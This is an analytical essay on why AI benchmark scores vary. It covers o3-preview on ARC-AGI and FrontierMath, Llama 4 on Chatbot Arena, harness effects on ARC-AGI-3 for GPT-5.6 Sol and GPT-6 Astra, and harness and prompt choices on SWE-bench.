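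Compute is the factor with the best evidence, because each model's score rose when it got more. The preview gained 11.8 points when it went from six samples to 1,024, and the released o3 gained 12 points when it went from low to medium effort. Even with six samples, the preview used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, far more than the released o3 at medium effort. The released o3 cost $2.52 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle at that setting, which would have bought at most 63,000 tokens at the launch price of $40 per million. It probably used fewer tokens on ARC-AGI-1, because those puzzles are easier.

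Compute therefore probably accounts for a good part of the gap, but we can't say how much. ARC Prize did not report what the preview scored with a single sample, or what the released o3 would score with a vote over six samples. Testing the released o3 that way would have been fairly cheap, and it would have shown how much of the gap remained when both models had six samples.

The effect of the ARC training is harder to judge. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested the released o3 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format. It did not test o3-preview, so its results can't isolate the effect of that model's training, but they give some idea of how a model without direct ARC training handles such puzzles.

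The researchers asked each model to state the rule it had used as well as draw the answer. At medium effort, with a tool for running code, o3 gave a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea for about 27% of its correct grids. People did so for about 7% of theirs, although roughly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Some of the models' rules relied on the numbers that stand for colours in the text version of a puzzle. Those numbers are arbitrary, so a rule that sorts shapes by them depends on the format rather than the concept. Practice on 300 puzzles in this format could plausibly teach a model more such shortcuts, but the researchers didn't test that.

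On ConceptARC, o3 at medium effort without the code tool solved 77.1% of the puzzles when it received them as text and 5.6% when it received them as images. ARC Prize uses text, so the released model's ability to read images gave it no direct advantage. It is unknown whether learning to handle images made the model worse at text puzzles, or what effects its smaller size and the product tuning had.

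### What did the record run cost?

Estimates of what the same preview runs cost have changed by a factor of ten. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate the cost by counting tokens and applying another model's price. The table shows approximate costs per semi-private puzzle. The first two are calculated from ARC Prize's published totals, and ARC Prize states the third directly.

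| Estimate | Price per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025, using the price of o1-pro | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025, using the price of o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that the lighter setup cost $6,677 to run on the 400 public puzzles, but it gave no cost for the heavier one. Readers could estimate that cost from the 172-fold difference in compute. The March revision led to headlines about a model that cost $30,000 per puzzle. Sherwood News noticed that the 1,024-sample result was missing from ARC Prize's leaderboard chart, which showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

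ARC Prize's results page still mixes two of these prices. It lists the lighter setup at $26 per semi-private puzzle and $167 per public puzzle, even though the public puzzles used fewer tokens each. The $167 figure matches the o1-pro price, so the foundation apparently missed that row when it updated the others in December 2025.

A list price is also a weak guide to how much computing a model needs. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of the released o3 by 80% "for the very same model", as Willison (2025) noted. Token and sample counts don't change with a company's pricing, so they are a better record of how much computing a run used.

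A released model passed the preview's best score about a year after the announcement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2025, at a cost that OpenAI said was roughly 390 times lower than o3-preview's. That is about $12 per puzzle if o3-preview cost $4,560 per puzzle. The cost would be almost 3,000 times lower using the March 2025 estimate for o3-preview, and about 290 times lower using the original estimate.

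In this case, the preview score overstated what customers could buy in April 2025 but was a good guide to what they could buy by the end of that year. Progress was faster still on ARC-AGI-2, where the released o3 scored 2.9% in April and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.9% in December.

### Was training on the public set cheating?

Some critics said OpenAI had cheated by training o3-preview on ARC puzzles. The usual reply is that the public training set exists for this purpose. Mitchell notes that ARC's organisers encourage researchers to study these puzzles. The leading entrants in the 2024 ARC Prize competition had also trained on them, often after generating many extra variations.

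Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, accepted that the test was legitimate under its own rules but objected to the presentation. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he says that viewers of the livestream could easily think o3 had attempted the puzzles without preparation, as a person would, with only a few examples of each rule. He says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added to the confusion by remarking that the company had not targeted the test. Marcus also says that the most informative experiment, running the model without ARC training, was missing, and that Chollet publicly agreed it would have been the best thing to present.

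OpenAI employees replied that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had not tuned the final checkpoint specifically for the test. This makes it unlikely that o3 was built only for ARC. We can't infer from it how much training on the puzzles helped, because a small amount of well-chosen data can teach a model a format.

ARC Prize's results offer a limited check for memorised answers. If the preview had learned the solutions to puzzles published online, it should have done much better on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, which are separate from the training set, than on the hidden, semi-private ones. With six samples, it scored 82.8% on the public puzzles and 75.7% on the semi-private ones. The 7.1-point gap has a standard error of about 4.7, so it could be due to chance, and it could also reflect a difference in difficulty. The small gap is some evidence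 against large-scale memorisation. But the comparison can't detect familiarity with the format, which would help equally on both sets.

Training on the format matters because Chollet wanted a test on which prior study would not help. A model's score after practice on 300 puzzles still measures its ability to solve new puzzles, since the hidden ones were different. But the score is weaker evidence that the model could handle an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

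The training also makes some comparisons unfair. OpenAI's launch chart compared o3-preview with the company's earlier models and, according to Marcus, left out specialised systems such as one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had scored about halfway between o1 and o3. ARC Prize said in its announcement that a large combination of low-compute competition programs could reach 81% on the fully private set. o3-preview's score is from the semi-private set, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that its lead over systems built for ARC was much smaller than its lead over GPT-4o.

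The accusation of cheating is wrong, because the rules allowed OpenAI to train on the practice set and ARC Prize disclosed in its announcement that it had. The accusation that the score was presented misleadingly is stronger. OpenAI could have answered it by publishing a score for the model without that training.

In April 2025, ARC Prize tested a different model from the one behind the December score, and used less compute. The April test was therefore not really a failed replication, although Marcus wrote after that month's release that the failure to replicate the ARC result readily "speaks volumes". The December score may well have been accurate for the system that produced it, but outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI never made that system available.

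The Decoder reported that after o3-preview, labs had made ARC a target and were tuning their systems for its particular logic. GPT-5.2 Pro's 90.5% may therefore also be partly due to familiarity with the puzzles.

### Llama 4 and private testing

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a simpler case of a lab testing one version and releasing another. When Meta launched the model in April 2025, it advertised a high rating on LMArena's Chatbot Arena. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and developers who downloaded Maverick got a different one. OpenAI's two versions of o3 were four months apart, but Meta had both versions of Maverick at launch and could have had Chatbot Arena visitors rate the one it was releasing.

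Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini recounts.

Meta had also tested many versions in private. Singh and colleagues identified 27 anonymous Meta models on Chatbot Arena shortly before the Llama 4 launch, and another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main site between January and March 2025, and academic labs had none. Companies did not have to publish the ratings of every model they tested, and the version on the public leaderboard was not necessarily the one customers could use.

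Part of the benefit of private testing is luck. The two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B each had a rating with a margin of error of about 21 points. If that margin is the usual 95% range, the standard deviation is about 11 points. The highest-rated of 27 equally good models would then be rated about 21 points too high on average. Real candidates also differ in quality, so a lab that picks the highest-rated one usually gains more than this. Some of the extra gain reflects a real ability to please Arena visitors, but that ability may not help with other work.

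The size of the total gain is uncertain. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper gives about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. But readers don't have to trust them to accept their finding that private testing raises ratings, because it follows from picking the highest of several noisy scores.

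### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI's December 2024 announcement also included a score for o3 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The Decoder reported that the model solved 25.2% of the problems, while earlier systems had solved no more than 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released o3, which scored about 10%.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said in the livestream that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology. After the release, OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the production model for speed and everyday use.

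Crouse (2025) points out in *OpenAI’s o3* that the test had also changed. OpenAI used a version with 180 problems, and Epoch AI used one with 290. Epoch AI, which took no part in OpenAI's runs, suggests possible causes for the gap: a more powerful harness, more test-time compute and the different set of problems.

The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 solved problems. Even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180 problems, the released o3 would have scored only 16% on the older version. The rest must come from the model, the compute, the harness or luck, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

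The dispute was more heated because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January, Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, and an agreement kept Epoch AI from revealing this until the o3 announcement. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions, except those to a reserve set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement.

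OpenAI had access to the solutions and could have trained on them, but neither score is evidence that it did. A score on the reserve set could have helped show whether it had.

The o3 scores of 25.2% and 10% are not comparable with the scores that labs reported in late 2026. Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

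### Provisional scores in 2026

Testers now label some early results more clearly. As of September 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* warned that results marked "preview" were unofficial and might rest on incomplete testing. In a note on one unreleased model, ARC Prize said that the cost was a provisional estimate based on the price of Gemini 3 Pro, and that it would retest the model after release. As with the early estimates for o3-preview, the final price may be quite different.

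A model labeled "preview" can still be available to the public. Outside developers could use Google's gemini-3-pro-preview, for example, and Epoch AI tested it through the ordinary public interface. A reader has to check whether customers could use the exact version tested, with the same settings.

Different settings alone can create such a gap, even under the same model name. During the Astra launch in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score went from 5.5% to 11.5% and back. OpenAI gave two explanations for the higher score, an effort level that it did not sell and fewer limits on the run, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from each.

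The 5.5% score is more useful to a customer if it reflects what OpenAI sells. A safety team also needs the 11.5% score, because people inside the company or anyone who stole the model could run it at the higher setting.

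## How much of an ARC-AGI-3 score comes from the harness?

The harness can change an ARC-AGI-3 score more than the model's reasoning effort does. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses at six effort settings. The model scored higher with the Provider Adapter harness than with the Standard harness at every setting, by 35.9 points at max effort and by 80.5 points at low effort. Both harnesses present the same games, but they differ in how much of its earlier work the model can still use when it chooses its next move.

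### What GPT-5.6 Sol was able to remember

ARC Prize began with one official harness, which it now calls the Standard harness. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games with this harness. This puzzled OpenAI, because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI staff reviewed the recorded games and found that the harness was deleting much of what the model had worked out.

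Each turn went roughly like this:

1. The harness sent the model the current board as text, together with the saved record of earlier boards, moves and replies.
2. The model reasoned in private and then wrote a visible reply ending in an action.
3. The harness carried out the action and saved the visible reply, but discarded the private reasoning.
4. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages.

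Suppose the model presses a key and a block turns. It reasons privately that the block must match a pattern in the corner and plans four more moves, but replies with only the name of the next key. On the next turn it can see the key press and the block's turn, but not its conclusion or plan, so it has to work them out again and may reach a different answer. The model could avoid this by writing its conclusions in the visible reply, but GPT models often didn't, which is why ARC Prize had rewritten its prompt in June.

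The 175,000-character limit also made models lose information from earlier in the game. A board has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, and each cell takes at least one character, so the record could hold at most 42 boards. Some actions produce an animation of several boards, which fills the record faster. Even short games can take more than 150 actions, so a model on a late level could no longer see how it had solved the early ones.

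The harness may explain some earlier findings. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings from the two models, which had both scored below 1%. The models often noticed what a key did without turning the observation into a general rule, mistook the game for a familiar one such as Tetris, or finished a level without learning how the game worked. GPT-5.5 kept changing its mind about what kind of game it was playing, as we would expect from a model that loses its reasoning after every move. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 more often settled on a wrong theory and stuck to it. Forgetting doesn't explain that so easily, so the harness was probably not the only problem.

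### Two settings that tripled the score

OpenAI repeated the test in July 2026 with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it on later turns. When the conversation gets too long, compaction replaces it with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning.

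On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. With the two settings, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says it used fewer tokens because a model that retains its plan doesn't have to work out the game again before each move, and because compaction shortens the conversation it has to read. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's recordings that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

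OpenAI ran the test itself and had a commercial interest in a higher score. But the explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize later saw a similar effect with Astra. OpenAI gives a figure only for the combined gain, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed.

The two settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, not from 7.8%, which was its score on the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also mixes results from different sets of games. It compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which was scored on the semi-private games with the official harness.

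We can't reliably convert Sol's public-game score into a semi-private one. With the official harness, Sol scored 5.5 points lower on the semi-private games than on the public ones. If it also lost 5.5 points with OpenAI's settings, it would score about 33% on the semi-private games, above Opus 5. If its score instead fell by the same proportion as with the official harness, it would score about 22%, below Opus 5.

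### Are the public games easier?

The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes the public games as deliberately easier because they serve as a demonstration. But according to the current testing policy, developers should expect higher scores on the semi-private games than on the public ones.

The available scores are higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones, which supports the launch paper. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize said this was because it had designed the public games to be easier. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

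The policy is newer, since it mentions Astra, but it includes no figures to support the reversal. The reversal could be a mistake, or it could reflect results from stronger models. A few public games are very hard, and once a model can solve nearly everything else, those games could pull its public score below its semi-private one. The public games were easier at least for the models of mid-2026. In the policy, ARC Prize also counts a gap of up to 15 points between the two sets as good agreement.

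### How ARC Prize changed its rules

At launch, ARC Prize said its official leaderboard would not use a harness, meaning that every model would get the same short prompt, with no tools and nothing built specially for the games. The official setup was still a harness, because software had to pass boards to the model and select what information to keep, and it discarded earlier information.

The ARC Prize Foundation wanted to exclude two kinds of preparation. First, a developer who has seen the public games can write a harness that already contains the answers. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scored 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. Second, a developer can build strategies for this kind of game into the harness, or train a model on thousands of similar games. In both cases, the score partly measures the work of the people who prepared the system.

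In response to OpenAI's experiment, François Chollet ruled out harnesses that were "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that a provider had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its API customers could use. Retained reasoning and compaction meet these conditions. The Decoder took his reply as an admission that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

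Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the settings and the cost were clearly reported. ARC Prize adopted this position in September 2026. It kept the Standard harness and added the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the provider's own features for retaining reasoning and compacting conversations. It now reports results from the two harnesses separately.

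The change is less of a reversal than it looks, because the launch paper already said that official scores should come from systems "served behind a general-purpose API". It also predicted that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up in those systems, and gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model, still includes scores without naming the harness, among them three from November 2026: 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% matches its Provider Adapter result, while the 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column comes from the Standard harness.

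### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

ARC Prize published these scores and costs for Astra in September 2026. All are for the 55 semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
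| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With the Provider Adapter harness, effort hardly affects the score. A single game counts for up to 1.8 points, so the gap between 98.0% and 99.9% is about one game.

With the Standard harness, scores depend heavily on reasoning effort, but Astra scored higher with reasoning off than at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this gap, which is probably too large to be due to chance.

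One possible explanation is that a model with reasoning switched off has to work through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, the model can reason briefly in private, but the harness discards that reasoning, so a little private reasoning could be worse than none. At higher settings, the model may reason well enough to rebuild its plan each turn or to write good notes. Comparing the length of Astra's visible replies at each setting would be a simple test.

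The notes can be very compact. In one game, Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of a moving part. In another, it noted the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. The Standard harness tests a model's skill at choosing what to write down. Sol's best official score was 7.8% and Astra's was 62.7%, so a better model can overcome much of the handicap.

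With reasoning off, Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% when it used the Provider Adapter harness, although there should have been little or no private reasoning to retain. If the setting works as its name suggests, most of that gain came from compaction or some other difference between the two harnesses. The Next Web points out that the 96.7% run beat the best Standard result by 34 points.

Max effort was the cheapest setting with both harnesses, even though more reasoning might be expected to cost more. A likely reason is that a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns, while one that doesn't keeps adding turns, and therefore costs, until it reaches the action limit. Across the public and semi-private games, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster than the Standard runs. They also used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting,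 out of a possible 480, that Astra solved with both harnesses. This token comparison therefore leaves out most of the cases in which the Standard harness did badly.

Astra still cost much more than human testers. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

At max effort with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so it did not reach these scores by trying everything. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games they could finish. It now says that frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules.

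### Harnesses built by outsiders

Outside developers have built harnesses that do more than retain reasoning and compact context, usually by letting the model write and run code. They report their own scores, which come from the 25 public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists many of these systems but warns that the foundation does not normally verify ARC-AGI-3 entries.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on why such harnesses work. The researchers, from Duke University, had computing credits from ARC Prize, which had also worked with them before launch. They added a log to ordinary coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. After every move, the harness writes the board, action, plan and current level to a text file, which it never shortens. The agent can search the file or write Python programs to analyse it.

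With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, the average single-attempt scores were:

| What the agent had | Score |
|---|---|
| All the usual tools, but no log | 24.0% |
| The log, and tools to read files | 23.1% |
| The log, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| The log, reading, search and Python | 38.3% |
| The log and all the usual tools | 41.2% |

A complete memory log was not enough without a good way to search it, and the tools were much less useful without the log. An agent that could only read the log did no better than one that had every tool but no log. Python helped more than any other tool, adding 11.1 points.

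In the game m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. The agent with the log wrote a simulation of the game without being told to, and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. The log made little difference in games where the current board shows nearly everything the player needs to know.

The log also made the agent less dependent on how much text the model could hold at once. When Fox and colleagues cut that limit from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the agent with the log scored 44.3%, no worse than before, while the agent without it did worse as the limit fell. This fits OpenAI's finding that the official harness hurt Sol's performance by making it forget, although PRO-LONG stores everything and compaction keeps a summary.

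Better models still scored higher with PRO-LONG. At the same 500-action limit, GPT-5.5 scored 60.1%, counting the best of five runs, and Claude Fable 5 scored 82.1%, counting the best of two. With up to 2,000 actions per game, Fable 5 scored 94.6% in a single attempt that cost about $1,500.

Another harness, Schema, has the model write a function that predicts the next board, check the function against past moves, and use it to plan. Its headline score of 99.0% combines runs by two models. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed the games on which Opus 4.8 had scored below 80%, and Schema's developers kept the better score for each game.

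That procedure raises the score because the second model is stronger and because keeping the better of two results favors lucky runs. Choosing the better result also requires knowing the score, which depends on human baselines that the model never sees. The runs that the developers kept cost $6,447, and the discarded ones would add to that. The kept runs also used up to 3,000 actions. When Fox and colleagues rescored them with a limit of 500, Schema got 84.4%, close to the 82.1% that PRO-LONG got from the best of two runs.

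The largest reported gains are for Claude Opus 5. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that combines Strands, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, with PRO-LONG's design. With this harness, Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts across the 25 public games and completed every level. NVIDIA reports 100% on the same games with its own agent system, AVO, which also used Opus 5.

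Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16% and concludes that a model without a harness leaves a lot of intelligence unused. But the two runs used different games, tools and memory. The official score may also understate what Opus 5 could do with the Standard harness, because ARC Prize tested the model only at high effort. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the testing window was too short to run more. The harness probably explains most of the 70-point gap, since Sol's and Opus 4.8's scores differed by only a few points between the two sets of games, but we can't attribute the whole gap to it.

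Strands Agents also says its setup is the same minimal harness that developers use in their products. Its published code uses the general toolkit but adds a program that runs the games, a log of the boards and a set of tools modelled on PRO-LONG's, not all of which come with the toolkit.

Adding memory and tools does not guarantee a high score. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to the public games and gave it memory and code execution. It scored 5.2% in May 2026 at a cost of $2,912. In June, Continual Harness, a system that rewrites its own instructions and skills as it plays, scored 20.5%. In July, Retrodict, a harness that makes the agent check each proposed rule against everything that has already happened before making another move, scored 99.9% for $654. These systems did not all use the same model, so the differences between their scores are not due to the harness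 alone.

### Does a good harness work on unfamiliar games?

ARC Prize's main evidence against special harnesses is a pre-launch experiment in which researchers built harnesses using only three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). The harnesses were then tested on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with an early harness from the Duke team. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

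The result for tr87 shows that Opus 4.6 could read the boards and send legal moves, so the text format did not cause its score of zero without the harness. The launch paper also concludes that a harness's success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

The experiment doesn't really support that second conclusion. The game tr87 was not one of the three the researchers had worked with, so the 97.1% was a success on an unfamiliar game. Together, the two results show that the benefit was uneven. The game bp35 is also an extreme case, since only two of fourteen people finished its last level. When Fox and colleagues later ran Fable 5 with PRO-LONG, that game accounted for $298 of the roughly $1,500 total cost.

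There is also some evidence that PRO-LONG helps outside ARC-AGI-3, and so does more than encode tricks for that benchmark. Fox and colleagues tried it on NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death ends the run, and let the agent keep its log across five consecutive games. GPT-5.6's best progress score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

A test on the semi-private games would be more convincing. ARC Prize has run Astra with PRO-LONG and described the programs it wrote. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs for finding routes, combat and moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with the actual board. But ARC Prize did not give a score for this setup. Until it publishes one, the near-perfect results of outside harnesses show only that AI agents can solve the public games.

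### Running code on ARC-AGI-2

Memory is less useful in ARC-AGI-2 because each puzzle appears all at once. Code can still help, since a solver can write a program for the rule it has in mind, run it on the example pairs and, if any output is wrong, revise the program before answering.

ARC Prize doesn't allow this in its standard tests, where the model can only read the puzzle and return a grid. It bans web search for a separate reason, to keep hidden puzzles from leaking onto the internet.

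Systems that write programs have done well under separate rules, but their scores don't isolate the effect of code. In September 2025, ARC Prize verified two results on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Eric Pang's system, which builds up a library of Python programs, scored 26.0% for $476. Jeremy Berman's system, which evolves instructions in plain English, scored 29.4% for $3,648. Berman had used Python programs in his earlier system for ARC-AGI-1.

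Both systems also generated and compared many candidates, which helps with or without code. Ryan Greenblatt did the same on ARC-AGI-1 in June 2024. He had a language model write and refine thousands of programs per puzzle and scored 43.0%, when GPT-4o scored 5% by answering directly. To measure what code execution adds, a tester would need to run one model on the same puzzles with and without code execution, keeping the number of attempts and the token budget fixed. The closest test to this on any version of ARC-AGI is the PRO-LONG comparison, where Python added 11.1 points on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

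### A neutral interface or native settings?

ARC Prize wants to know whether a model can cope with something new without help. People at its testing centre worked out the games without instructions. If a model needs engineers to build it a memory system, some of the intelligence behind the score belongs to the engineers. A system with human-level general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what is worth writing down. The Standard harness tests whether a model can do this, and it gives every provider's model the same interface, so a higher score can't be due to a better-designed harness.

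OpenAI argues that customers rarely use its models without their earlier reasoning. It trains the models to reason privately and build on that reasoning later, and its products keep the reasoning, so removing it creates a condition the models were not trained for. Any developer can switch on the two settings, and Astra was faster, cheaper and far better with them. The Standard score would badly mislead someone who wants to know what the model can do at work.

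Testing every model through the same interface can also be unfair. If the harness deletes private reasoning, a model that reasons in its visible reply loses little of its reasoning, while a model that reasons privately loses nearly all of it. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, the official scores were less comparable than they appeared.

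The comparison with people supports OpenAI's position on memory. Human testers and AI systems received the same prompt and boards, but the human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and Sol could not. ARC Prize's statement that both received identical information is therefore true only of the prompt and boards, and retaining a model's reasoning makes the test more like the one people took. Code execution has the opposite effect, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize is right to treat PRO-LONG's results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

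A weakness of the Provider Adapter harness is that outsiders can't inspect the reasoning it preserves. They can't check what a provider's compaction keeps, or whether the provider has tuned it for games like these. Chollet's rule excludes settings developed for the benchmark, but ARC Prize has to rely largely on the provider's word about why it developed a setting.

The Standard harness doesn't fully solve that problem either. Every provider gets the same prompt and boards, but ARC Prize can't guarantee that only a model is answering. According to the launch paper, a model might use its own tools behind the API, where ARC Prize can't see them.

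## What besides the model goes into a SWE-bench score?

SWE-bench sets the tasks and the tests that grade them, but developers choose the harness. They also decide how many patches the model may write for each task, how much memory and time it gets and, in practice, which tasks to count. In 2025, choices like these caused scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to range from 65% to 80.2%.

### One bug, from report to patch

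In one SymPy bug, the function kernS crashes on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1). To run a model on this bug, a minimal harness might open a container, an isolated environment that holds SymPy's code from before the fix, and send the model the issue and some general instructions. The model hasn't seen any code yet, so it might reply with a command that searches the files for "kernS". The harness would then run the command and add the output to the conversation.

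The model then retrieves the lines around the match, where the function uses a variable called kern before giving it a value. To confirm the crash, it writes and runs a short script that calls the function on the expression from the issue. It edits the faulty line, then runs the script again along with SymPy's existing tests. When it signals that it has finished, the harness collects the changed lines into a patch, which counts only if it passes the hidden tests.

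Anthropic's account of the harness it built for Claude 3.5 Sonnet includes a real run that followed much the same order. The model reproduced the error, edited the code, reran its script and submitted after 12 steps. Some other tasks took it more than 100 turns.

### One model, several harnesses

The largest harness effects date from the benchmark's early days, when some harnesses gave the model no way to explore the code. GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite with one of these harnesses and 28.3% with a later system called CodeR. A safety team that had used only the first harness would have measured about a tenth of the score GPT-4 reached with CodeR. OpenAI concluded in 2024 that risk assessments must allow for outside improvements of this kind and that testing must continue after training ends.

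By 2025, labs were training their models to work as agents, and a model could score nearly as high with a very simple harness as with a more elaborate one. The developers of mini-SWE-agent, who also work on SWE-bench, announced it on the programming forum Hacker News (2025). The agent itself is about 100 lines of code that read a command from the model's reply, run it and send back the output. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 65% with it, compared with about 70% with most of the more elaborate harnesses.

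Anthropic reported 72.7% for Sonnet 4, also with a simple harness. It says the harness had two tools, a command line and a file editor. The 7.7-point gap must come partly from smaller choices, such as the prompt, the thinking allowance or the temperature. Early versions of mini-SWE-agent set the temperature to zero for every model that supported it, and one model in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues lost 11 points at that setting. Nobody has published a test that separates these causes for Sonnet 4.

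Prompts can include specific instructions about how the model should work. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, Anthropic added an instruction to use tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", and to write tests before attempting the fix. Anthropic disclosed the addition and called it minor, but a customer who only pastes in a bug report will be using the model differently.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness changed SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It adds that harnesses matter more for weaker models. OpenAI also reports gains of up to 3% from using its newer Responses API instead of the older standard one.

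Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* concludes that scores depend largely on the quality of the model. Augment sells coding software, so it had little reason to play down the harness. Its conclusion is compatible with the evidence that the harness matters, because the two findings concern different comparisons. According to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, Anthropic's own scores rose from 22.0% for Claude 3 Opus to 81.42% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. No harness effect measured on a recent model comes close to that 59-point gain. But rival models released around the same time are often only one or two points apart, so a change of harness can easily decide which one is ahead.

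### The same harness for every model

One remedy is to run every model with the same harness. Vals AI, an independent tester, does this because SWE-bench measures the harness and the model together, and each lab handles that differently. Its minimal harness offers only a command line. SWE-bench's maintainers also use one harness, mini-SWE-agent, for every model and publish the results as "bash only", after the standard command-line program. They say they don't tune the setup for higher scores.

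In February 2026, they ran the then-current models on all 500 Verified tasks. The table compares some of the results, as listed in Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), with the labs' own scores. The labs' scores for MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-5.2 are from Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*, a third-party list.

| Model | Lab's own score | mini-SWE-agent, February 2026 | Difference |
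|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.4% (February 2026) | 75.6% | 5.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% (February 2026) | 75.8% | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% (December 2025) | 72.8% | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% (September 2025) | 72.8% | 4.4 |

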